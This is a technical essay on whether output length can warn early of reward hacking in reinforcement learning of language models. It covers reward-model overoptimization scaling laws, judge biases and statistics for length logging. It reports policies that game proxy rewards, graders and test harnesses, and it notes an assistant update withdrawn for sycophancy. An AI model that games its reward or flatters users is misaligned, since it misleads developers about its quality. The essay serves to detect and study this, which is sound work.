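# Output length as an early warning of reward exploitation in language model training

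## Proxy rewards, their exploitation, and what an early warning must do

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text and usually fine-tune it on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats with new batches for hundreds or thousands of steps. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The score is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, or how well the answer does what the developers wanted. Developers can't measure the true reward directly, so they estimate it using people's judgments or a stronger, independent judge model.

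Sometimes the proxy reward rises because of a flaw in the scoring while the true reward stalls or falls. This is *reward exploitation*, which most papers call reward hacking. The length of the policy's outputs often shifts when this happens, and counting tokens takes almost no compute, so many practitioners monitor length for signs of exploitation. Whether length is a useful warning depends first on how the scoring goes wrong and how fast.

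### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. It learns to give each answer a number R that reproduces those choices. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that people prefer the first answer is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, its scores are unreliable for answers unlike any in that set.

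In rubric-based training, a general-purpose language model, the judge, scores each answer against written criteria. This suits tasks such as creative writing or health advice, where no program can check the answer, but it also lets the judge's biases directly affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery and self-praise among the things that judges are known to overrate.

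Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of two such rewards, one for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs. For the same reason, when they later trained DeepSeek-R1 on general requests as well, they used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. Programs can also miss bad reasoning. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented derivation as much as a sound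 proof.

### From scores to updates

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses one of two algorithms. John Schulman and colleagues introduced the first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO weights each update by the *advantage*, which is how much better an output did than expected. In language-model training, a separate value model, usually about as large as the policy, predicts how well the output will do. PPO also clips the update, so once the probability of a choice has moved a set distance from its old value, moving it further in the favoured direction brings no more gain.

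Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several outputs for each prompt (16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy.

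The arithmetic also explains how exploitation starts. When one answer in the group happens to contain something the scorer overvalues and outscores the others, it becomes a little more likely next time. A flaw that no sampled answer triggers has no effect on training. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge for each of eight training runs and saw no exploitation in two of them. They think the rewarded behaviour was probably too rare in those tasks for the policy to sample it.

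Many recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. To estimate it, the training code samples outputs from the policy, takes the log-probability of each under the policy and under the reference, and averages the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this estimate from the reward keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model has learned to score. The penalty is becoming less common, though. *Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course on post-training, lists 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that omit it. GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi's recent recipes have no reference policy at all. In the TMax recipe, from Lambert's own team, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward,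 so the final version sets it to zero. Without the penalty, the training code no longer produces KL divergence from the starting model as a by-product, but it still produces output length, which can be used to monitor the run.

### The two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted proxy reward and an approximation of true reward over the same runs. Human judgements at every point would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO against a proxy alone, in most runs with no KL penalty, and scored its outputs with the gold model without using those scores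 in training.

The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, peaked, and went down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the proxy selects the highest-scoring of n answers, the fit was R(d) = d (α − βd). In both fits, α sets how fast real gains come and β sets how strongly the decline offsets them. Under reinforcement learning, a larger proxy model left α almost unchanged and lowered β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Policy size had little effect on the timing of the peak, which came at nearly the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

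We can use the first formula to estimate how prompt a warning has to be. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and a policy that travels k times that far keeps a share k(1 − ln k) of the peak gain. It keeps 97% of the gain at 1.25 times the peak distance, 89% at 1.5 times, 61% at twice, and none at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to training time. So in runs like theirs, an alarm somewhat after the peak would still have saved most of the benefit. I would not count on this where a policy suddenly discovers a flaw in a test program, since the decline there need not be smooth.

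They attribute most of the decline to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy model was trained on, and they use length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, the proxy model would learn to score longer answers higher in every case, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after this stopped improving them. They had seen this in related experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

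The KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not increase it at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training early. This result may be sensitive to training settings. A penalty that works this way is an alternative to an early warning, but a cruder one, because someone has to choose its strength before the run begins.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

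The gold model was a stand-in for people, and the experiments could not capture cases where the labels miss what people want. The shape has still held up well. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score. They also tried adding a length correction to the training objective. It did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, an early sign that length can be just one of several forms that overoptimization takes.

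In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) related the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best attainable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. In their theory, the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies only a fixed increase in drift. They tested best-of-n selection and reweighting of fixed samples, and left policy training to future work.

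In the six runs where Wang, Hao and colleagues observed exploitation, its *onset* (the step at which it begins by a stated measurable rule) ranged from step 68 to step 478, depending on the planted bias and the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies to write code and found that onset varied substantially even between repeated runs of one recipe. The rate of exploitation at the start did not determine when it would take over. A team therefore cannot note when exploitation began in one run and rely on stopping before that step in the next. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but also describes, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, policies that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

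### Why not measure quality directly?

Cost is the main obstacle to using human labels to detect exploitation of a proxy reward. Gao and colleagues note that the differences are small, so detecting them takes a great many labels, and a training run would need a fresh batch for each measurement. Held-out prompts do not help if the same proxy scores the responses. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy really does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old ones, so the usual check for overfitting does not detect the problem.

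A second reward model is a cheaper substitute. Anthropic once split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and scored the policy with both. A gap between the scores reveals errors specific to one model, but not biases present in both halves of the data, which could easily include a preference for long answers.

Even extensive evaluation covers only the behaviors someone thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised nearly anything users said, then withdrew it within days. In Lambert's account, the offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers had said it felt off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

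Output length is an appealing signal because it can be recorded at every training step without a judge, labels or a reference model, since the policy has already generated the tokens. A timely warning would also be useful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a purpose-built detector called MOP to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained the same way without early stopping and to one trained with a KL penalty. Using length instead would require evidence that it can do a similar job with far less information.

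### Four tests, and three claims that people run together

A useful early warning must come before the damage. Its *lead time* is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event it should precede, and a report must specify whether that event is the onset of exploitation or the loss of quality. The warning must also fire in most exploited runs; an exploited run without an alarm is a *miss*. It should stay silent in most healthy runs, because every *false alarm* leads to an investigation or a needless stop. It must also take fewer resources than measuring quality directly.

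Output length easily meets the requirement that an early warning be quick to compute. The other requirements are harder to meet, and false alarms are especially hard to avoid when exploitation is rare. Suppose 10 runs in 100 exploit the reward, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also fires in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Two thirds of its alarms are then false. Length often grows in healthy runs too. For example, the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew longer throughout training while its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The benefit of a quick measure also depends on what else a team measures. If a team already runs a proper quality check every hundred steps, length is useful only for what it reveals between checks.

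Discussions of length as a warning tend to merge three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that length changes during exploitation. A policy that learns to praise its own answers will probably write more words, even though the judge rewards the praise and not the length. Two curves from one exploited run are enough to show this.

The claim that length is being exploited is about the scorer, and supporting it requires showing that the proxy reward rises with length when quality does not, as Singhal and colleagues found for several reward models. Where this holds, length measures the exploit itself, so it may give little or no warning before the exploit begins. It can still give warning before quality falls, since longer answers may really be better for a while, as in the rising part of the gold curve. But in that phase, a run that will later lose quality looks much like one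 that is simply improving.

An early warning depends on the claim that length changes first, which does not follow from either of the other claims. A policy could settle into an exploit for a hundred steps before its outputs became noticeably longer or shorter. Its output length could also drift early on as a by-product of something the scorer never rewarded. Testing the claim requires dated records that include length at every step, an onset of exploitation determined without reference to length, and enough runs, including healthy ones, to distinguish a consistent pattern from isolated cases.

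## Recording length so that a change can be interpreted

Most training code already plots the mean number of tokens per output at each step. That mean rises when the policy starts writing more, but also when a batch happens to contain harder prompts or when a few outputs never stop. A team that stores only the mean can't tell these causes apart afterwards, so it should store one row per output, with the step, the prompt's identifier, the token counts, the reward and the reason generation stopped. At 512 outputs a step, these rows take up a few tens of kilobytes per step, and the team can later use them to compute everything below.

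### What to count

Length should be the number of tokens the policy generated, excluding the prompt, padding and text returned by tools. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, notes that the training code already stores each output's tokens with a completion mask, which marks the positions the policy wrote. Length is the sum of that mask. It is easy to count the wrong tokens, and doing so raises no error. Training code pads short outputs to match the longest in the batch, so a count that includes padding gives every output the length of the longest one. A count that includes tool results grows whenever a search returns a longer page. Characters are a poor substitute for tokens because the length limit and the training loss both work on tokens, but character counts help when comparing models that split text into tokens differently.

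If a policy reasons before it answers, the log should count the tokens in the reasoning and the final answer separately. Suppose the policy writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. If padding doubles the answer's length, the total rises by only 6%, even though a judge that reads only the answer may be rewarding the padding. If an output hits the length limit during the reasoning, it has no answer. The log should record the answer length as missing rather than zero, because zeros would make more truncation look like shorter answers.

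### Medians, upper percentiles and the truncation rate

Output lengths vary widely even when the policy stays the same. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled outputs to the same prompts from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For six example prompts, the longest output was two to four times the median length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports similarly heavy tails for 1,000 chat prompts with 100 responses each.

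A few runaway outputs can move the mean. If 10 of 512 outputs run to 16,000 tokens instead of 1,200, the mean rises by 289 tokens, or 24%, while the median hardly changes. But the median also barely changes when an exploit appears in one output in twenty. The 90th percentile is more sensitive to such an exploit. It is also fairly steady in a batch of 512, because about 51 outputs lie above it, compared with only five above the 99th.

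The length limit also hides growth. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, outputs that finish average 1,150, and the truncation rate climbs from 5% to 30%. The overall mean rises from 1,193 to 1,405, but nobody knows how long the truncated outputs would have been. The mean of the finished outputs can stay at 1,150 because it excludes outputs that grew past the limit. Percentiles are more reliable. The median is unaffected by the limit until half the outputs reach it, though the 90th percentile stays at 2,000 once the truncation rate passes 10%. The plot should show the truncation rate beside every length curve, since the curve can't be interpreted without it, and mark any step where someone changed the limit.

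Truncation also changes what the policy learns. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to monitoring GRPO, gives the example of a half-written function that fails to compile and scores zero even though it was heading toward a correct solution. The policy then learns that shorter outputs are safer. Comparing the rewards of truncated and finished outputs shows whether this is happening.

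### Splitting by reward

The average length of all outputs can change even when the average lengths of correct and incorrect outputs stay the same. If correct outputs average 1,000 tokens, incorrect ones average 1,800, and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, the overall average falls from 1,400 to 1,200. Separate curves for correct and incorrect outputs would both be flat. Separate curves also show when only incorrect outputs are getting longer, which the training loss alone can cause.

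Hard prompts tend to produce both longer outputs and more mistakes, so it is better to compare lengths within each prompt, subtracting the mean length of its incorrect outputs from that of its correct ones. If the reward is a continuous score, each prompt's outputs can be split into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves instead. The score used for the split should exclude any length penalty. Otherwise the penalty pushes long outputs into the lower half, and the difference in length reflects only the penalty.

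### How much of a change is noise

As an example, a training step might sample 8 outputs for each of 64 prompts, and the output lengths might have a mean of 1,200 tokens and a standard deviation of 800. If all 512 lengths were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 800/√512, or about 35 tokens.

They aren't independent, because a prompt that needs a long answer tends to get eight of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate draws. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. For groups of equal size, the correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the mean:

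design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the lengths of two outputs to the same prompt. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.6, it is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.2, to about 81 tokens, so the 512 outputs estimate mean length about as precisely as 98 independent ones would. A 5% rise (60 tokens) is less than one standard error and looks like noise, while a 20% rise (240 tokens) is about three standard errors.

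This assumes the baseline is averaged over enough earlier steps that its error hardly matters. If the baseline is a single earlier step, the standard error of the difference is about 114 tokens, so the same 20% rise is only about two standard errors.

A correlation of 0.6 may be low. On chat prompts, Wang, Qian and colleagues found that guessing the same length for every prompt missed Qwen's median length for a prompt by 265 tokens on average, while individual outputs typically fell 56 tokens from their own prompt's median. The ratio between these distances was smallest for Llama on coding, where they were 38 and 27 tokens. Treating the squares of the distances as variances gives correlations from about 0.66 to 0.96 across the eight combinations of model and task. This crude method gives too little weight to rare, very long outputs, and neither model writes long reasoning. A team can get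 a better estimate of ρ from its own stored rows.

Most of the noise comes from which prompts are in the batch, so extra outputs per prompt reduce it very little. Doubling them to 16 lowers the standard error from 81 to 79 tokens, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 57. Averaging over steps also reduces the noise, which is why Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a chapter of a book on building reasoning models, plots response length with a moving average. With 64 new prompts at each step, a ten-step average has a standard error of about 25 tokens, but it lags the policy by about five steps.

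The design effect applies to means. For a median or a percentile, a team can resample whole prompts with replacement, recompute the statistic each time and look at the spread of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in the same way, because paraphrases of one question are not independent either.

### A fixed prompt set

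A change in the mix of prompts can shift the mean output length, and more data from the training batches won't correct for this. If half the prompts are easy and get 800-token responses, while the other half are hard and get 1,600-token responses, the mean is 1,200 tokens. If the hard share rises to 70%, the mean becomes 1,360, a 13% increase with no change in the policy.

The mix of prompts behind a length curve can change without anyone editing the dataset. The main example in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the manual for an open-source training library, enables dynamic filtering, which drops samples according to their scores. This is usually done to skip prompts that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. As the policy improves, more of the easy prompts are dropped, so a length curve computed after filtering can rise just because the remaining prompts are harder.

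To make changes in length interpretable, a team should keep some prompts out of training and run the policy on them at regular intervals, with the same instructions, sampling settings and length limit each time. The prompts should cover each main type of task. The length limit can be higher than the one used in training, to reveal growth that the training limit hides. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model should answer the prompts several times to provide a baseline. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) also recommends this step. Lowering the sampling temperature would make the lengths less random, but Miller advises against it for evaluations because it changes the behaviour under study.

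Repeating the prompts also removes much of the noise. In the illustrative batch, the total variance is 800², or 640,000. With a correlation of 0.6 between outputs to the same prompt, 384,000 of that comes from differences between prompts and 256,000 from variation within each prompt's outputs. If every prompt's typical length shifts by about the same amount, subtracting each prompt's baseline removes the variance between prompts. The remaining standard error is √(256,000/512), or about 22 tokens.

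| Outputs measured | Standard error (tokens) | 5% rise, in standard errors | 20% rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 new prompts × 8 | 81 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 64 new prompts × 16 | 79 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 128 new prompts × 8 | 57 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 512 new prompts × 8 | 29 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Same 64 prompts × 8 | 22 | 2.7 | 10.7 |

All rows assume a settled baseline. The OpenRLHF example uses 128 prompts with 8 outputs each, and Lambert gives 256 to 1,024 prompts as the usual range for PPO. Many real batches are therefore less noisy than the illustrative batch, but the fixed set of 64 prompts still does slightly better than 512 new prompts.

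Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found similar gains for accuracy. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two models fell from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when the comparison used the same problems and averaged repeated answers. Wang also points out that a curve measured repeatedly on the same questions doesn't show the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The 22-token figure has this limitation because it describes only those 64 prompts. If the change in length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the standard error for prompts in general is about 34 tokens.

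Running the set twice on the same saved policy is also a useful check, because any difference between the runs is noise. If the difference is often much larger than the calculated error allows, something is wrong with the calculation or the setup. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for benchmark scores, implements standard errors for repeated outputs and paired questions, and the same arithmetic works for token counts.

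### What training libraries log by default

Three widely used open-source libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, cover only part of this. The information on TRL comes from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page, which lists 1.6.0 as the latest release. The other sources are verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明* ("Training configuration parameters and metrics") and the guide to OpenRLHF 0.10.2.

| Library | Output length | Truncation rate | Length on a fixed set |
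|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Mean, minimum and maximum, for all outputs and for finished ones; excludes tool tokens | Yes | Yes, if the team supplies an evaluation set |
| verl | Mean, minimum and maximum, with and without aborted samples | Yes | Not among the listed validation metrics |
| OpenRLHF | "Generation length" | Not listed | Periodic evaluation available; length not listed |

None of the three pages lists a median, a percentile, length split by reward, or separate counts for the reasoning and the answer. NVIDIA's NeMo RL is similar. Among the training metrics NVIDIA lists for export, the length measure is mean generated tokens per sample.

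Some of verl's defaults can mislead. An aborted sample has length zero but still counts towards the main average, so if 5% of samples abort, the mean is 5% too low. The series for non-aborted samples leaves these samples out. verl validates once before training, but it doesn't validate at intervals afterwards unless the team sets a frequency. For policies that use tools, it logs the number of turns and tool calls, which helps show whether a longer output comes from more turns or longer ones.

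Recording the missing statistics takes little code. verl has a setting that saves the outputs of every step to disk, and a custom reward function in OpenRLHF can return extra values for the log. That function already receives each output's text and the reference answer, so it is a convenient place to compute length separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

### Cost compared with an independent judge

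Unlike a token count, a judge model needs its own memory (about 14 GB for the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, by Lambert's figures) and has to process the responses it scores. In the illustrative batch, those responses total about 614,000 tokens per step, plus the prompts.

Scoring one output per prompt cuts the judge's reading to about 77,000 tokens, which many teams could manage, but the measured pass rate is imprecise. With 64 pass-or-fail verdicts and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes 625 verdicts. A judge that scores a small sample at each step will therefore be slow to detect a gradual loss of quality. The run in Manning's chapter follows a common compromise, recording response length at every step and accuracy every 50 steps.

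With a fixed prompt set, most of the compute goes to generating the outputs. Generating 8 outputs for each of 64 prompts takes about as much generation as one illustrative training step, so doing it every 50 steps adds about 2% more generation. Having a judge score those outputs takes little additional compute, so I would do it every time.

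## Checking whether a reward model pays for length

In RLHF, a rise in output length is more informative when the team knows how the reward model scores long answers. The team can test this before training with the reward model, labeled comparisons and a few thousand outputs from the starting policy. It can repeat most of the tests on policies saved during training.

### Longer summaries in early RLHF

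Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The policies still learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones, because labelers tended to prefer them. On news articles, which weren't used in the reinforcement learning, the larger policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, up from 127 for the model it started from, and the smaller policy's averaged 166, up from 138.

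Labelers preferred the larger policy's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. To find out how much of this came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices:

log-odds that people prefer A to B = q(A) − q(B) + γ log(length of A / length of B)

Here q is a fitted quality for each policy and γ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. If γ were 1, a summary 25% longer than the other would have 25% better odds, enough to turn a 65% preference into 70%. The actual correction was about this large, and with length controlled, people still preferred the policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

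The correction probably also removes some real quality, because labelers saw the biggest improvement in coverage (how much of the post's important information a summary includes), and covering more is hard without using more words.

A length-controlled comparison also becomes unreliable when two sets of outputs barely overlap in length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same research, reports that labelers rated the larger policy's news summaries above the human-written ones once length was controlled. But the policy's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, while the human-written ones averaged 314. Comparing them at equal length requires extending the fitted line far beyond the length of almost every summary the policy wrote. Before relying on a length-controlled score, a team should plot the two length distributions together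 to check that they overlap enough.

### Before training, compare the reward model with people

The quickest check is to count how often the preferred answer in the training comparisons is the longer one. Singhal and colleagues did this for three datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, made by people, of answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, with upvotes deciding which answer counts as better.
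- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote, with instructions designed to make one reply better than the other.

The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These preferences are mild, but the scores from reward models trained on these datasets correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight outputs per prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. It averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest preference for length in its data but the highest correlation in its reward model, so counting how often the longer answer is preferred can't replace testing the reward model.

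GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group. If the team standardizes the lengths in the same way, the slope of reward against length equals this correlation. At 0.72, an output one standard deviation longer than its group's mean gets an advantage of about +0.72 on average. Some of that advantage may come from better content in the longer outputs.

The reward models' confidence helps explain their length bias. For each training pair, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other one. Most differences stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from most pairs. When a model scored two answers far apart, it usually gave the longer one the higher score, even in most of the pairs it got wrong. A team can run a similar check on held-out comparisons by sorting them by score difference and looking at the pairs where the model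 scored the rejected answer much higher. If the rejected answer was the longer one in nearly all of these pairs, the reward model is relying on length instead of content.

The team needs people's choices on the same pairs to separate bias from a reasonable preference for detail. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries sampled from their larger supervised model. Labelers chose the longer summary in 56.9% of comparisons, and the larger reward model scored it higher in 60.3%. Only the excess of 3.4 percentage points counts as bias, and it is much smaller than the reward model's overall tendency to score longer summaries higher. On summaries from the trained policy, the figures were 55.8% and 59.8%, but there were fewer comparisons, so that difference could be noise.

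A sharper test is to compare summaries with edited versions of themselves. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labelers compare the two versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both favored the improved version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still favored the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is used. An average over all edits would have hidden most of this difference, because labelers lengthened summaries more often than they shortened them.

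Padding tests need no labelers, because the team already knows that the added text is worthless. In one test, the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The larger reward model scored the doubled title higher in about 42% of cases, and the smaller one in about 15%. In another test, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't looking for advice. The smaller model scored the padded version higher in about 66% of cases, and the larger one in about 26%. Because the two models failed most often on different padding, a team should try several kinds, such as repeated sentences, generic caveats and an offer of further help. Two hundred pairs of each kind give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to find failures this common.

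### During training, split the reward gain by length

Once training starts, the team can measure how much of the gain in reward comes from longer outputs and how much from better outputs of the same length. Suppose short outputs score 0, medium ones 1 and long ones 2, and that training never changes these scores. The policy begins with 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long outputs, and ends with 10%, 30% and 60%. The mean reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5 entirely because the outputs got longer, though the rise would look like excellent progress on a training plot.

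For real runs, let p be the share of outputs in a length band before training and q the share afterwards, with r and s the band's mean rewards before and after. Then, summing over the bands,

change in mean reward = Σ (q − p)(r + s)/2 + Σ (p + q)(s − r)/2

The first sum is the gain from moving outputs into different bands, and the second is the gain within bands. In the example, the second sum is zero. If every band had also improved by 0.25, the mean would have reached 1.75, and the gain within bands would be 0.25 of the total 1.25, or 20%.

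In each setting, Singhal and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, usually for 150 to 200 steps, and compared its outputs with the starting model's on 500 held-out prompts. They grouped the outputs into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured the reward gain within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
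| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from longer outputs. On Stack, a much smaller share did, but its outputs were already close to the 256-token limit before training, and nearly all of them must have reached it afterwards. Singhal and colleagues point out that this left the policy little room to earn more reward through length, and add that technical answers may also give a reward model more to score besides length. A high share of gain within length bands is therefore weak reassurance if the truncation rate is also high.

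The calculation needs bands that contain outputs from both policies. Few bands did on WebGPT and Stack, so the researchers trained again with the KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT's outputs much closer to their original lengths. The share of gain within bands was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so the pattern persisted. Comparing each saved policy with the one saved just before it also gives more overlap, because neighboring policies produce outputs of more similar lengths. The changes between successive policies add up exactly to the change over the whole run.

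Wide bands can also distort the result, because outputs can grow longer without leaving their band. If the reward rises by 0.005 per token and the outputs in a 100-token band grow by 50 tokens, length adds 0.25 to the gain within that band. Repeating the calculation with bands half as wide shows whether this matters. As with length curves, both policies should answer the same prompts.

### Train one policy on length alone

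A small control run can show whether the learned reward teaches anything that a plain length target would not. Singhal and colleagues replaced their reward models with

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

which is highest when an output is exactly L tokens long. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and kept the KL penalty. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI models, then compared the results with the starting model's outputs. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%.

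The simulated annotators may prefer long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that can't fully explain why the policy trained on length alone did well. When the researchers sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT outputs averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's outputs averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the length-only policy's outputs averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy produced longer outputs on both datasets but won fewer comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its outputs with description instead.

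To show that a reward model works, a policy trained with it should therefore beat both the starting model and a policy trained only to hit a length target. The two policies should be trained with the same KL penalty and evaluated by the same judge. Each run in that study took about 16 hours on two GPUs, so this control is practical for a team that can first try its recipe on a small model.

### Changing the recipe did not solve the problem everywhere

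Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the lengthening. They tested four changes to the PPO stage: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards using running averages, subtracting reward from long outputs, and leaving long outputs out of the updates. They also tested three changes to the reward model's training data. One balanced the data so that, for each difference in length, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. Another added pairs in which the worse answer was a good answer to some other question. A third kept only the half or so of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

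Each cell below gives the mean output length in tokens, followed by how often the simulated annotators preferred the policy to one trained with standard PPO. A dash marks a combination with no usable result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
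| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long outputs left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes worked in all three settings. Changes to the PPO stage often shortened the outputs, but never to the starting model's length, and they always lowered the reward. Some of the lower preference rates may also come from annotators who mark short answers down.

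Balancing the data worked very well on Stack, where the outputs became shorter than the starting model's and annotators preferred them. On WebGPT it lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that most of its earlier accuracy had come from length. On RLCD the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favored longer answers.

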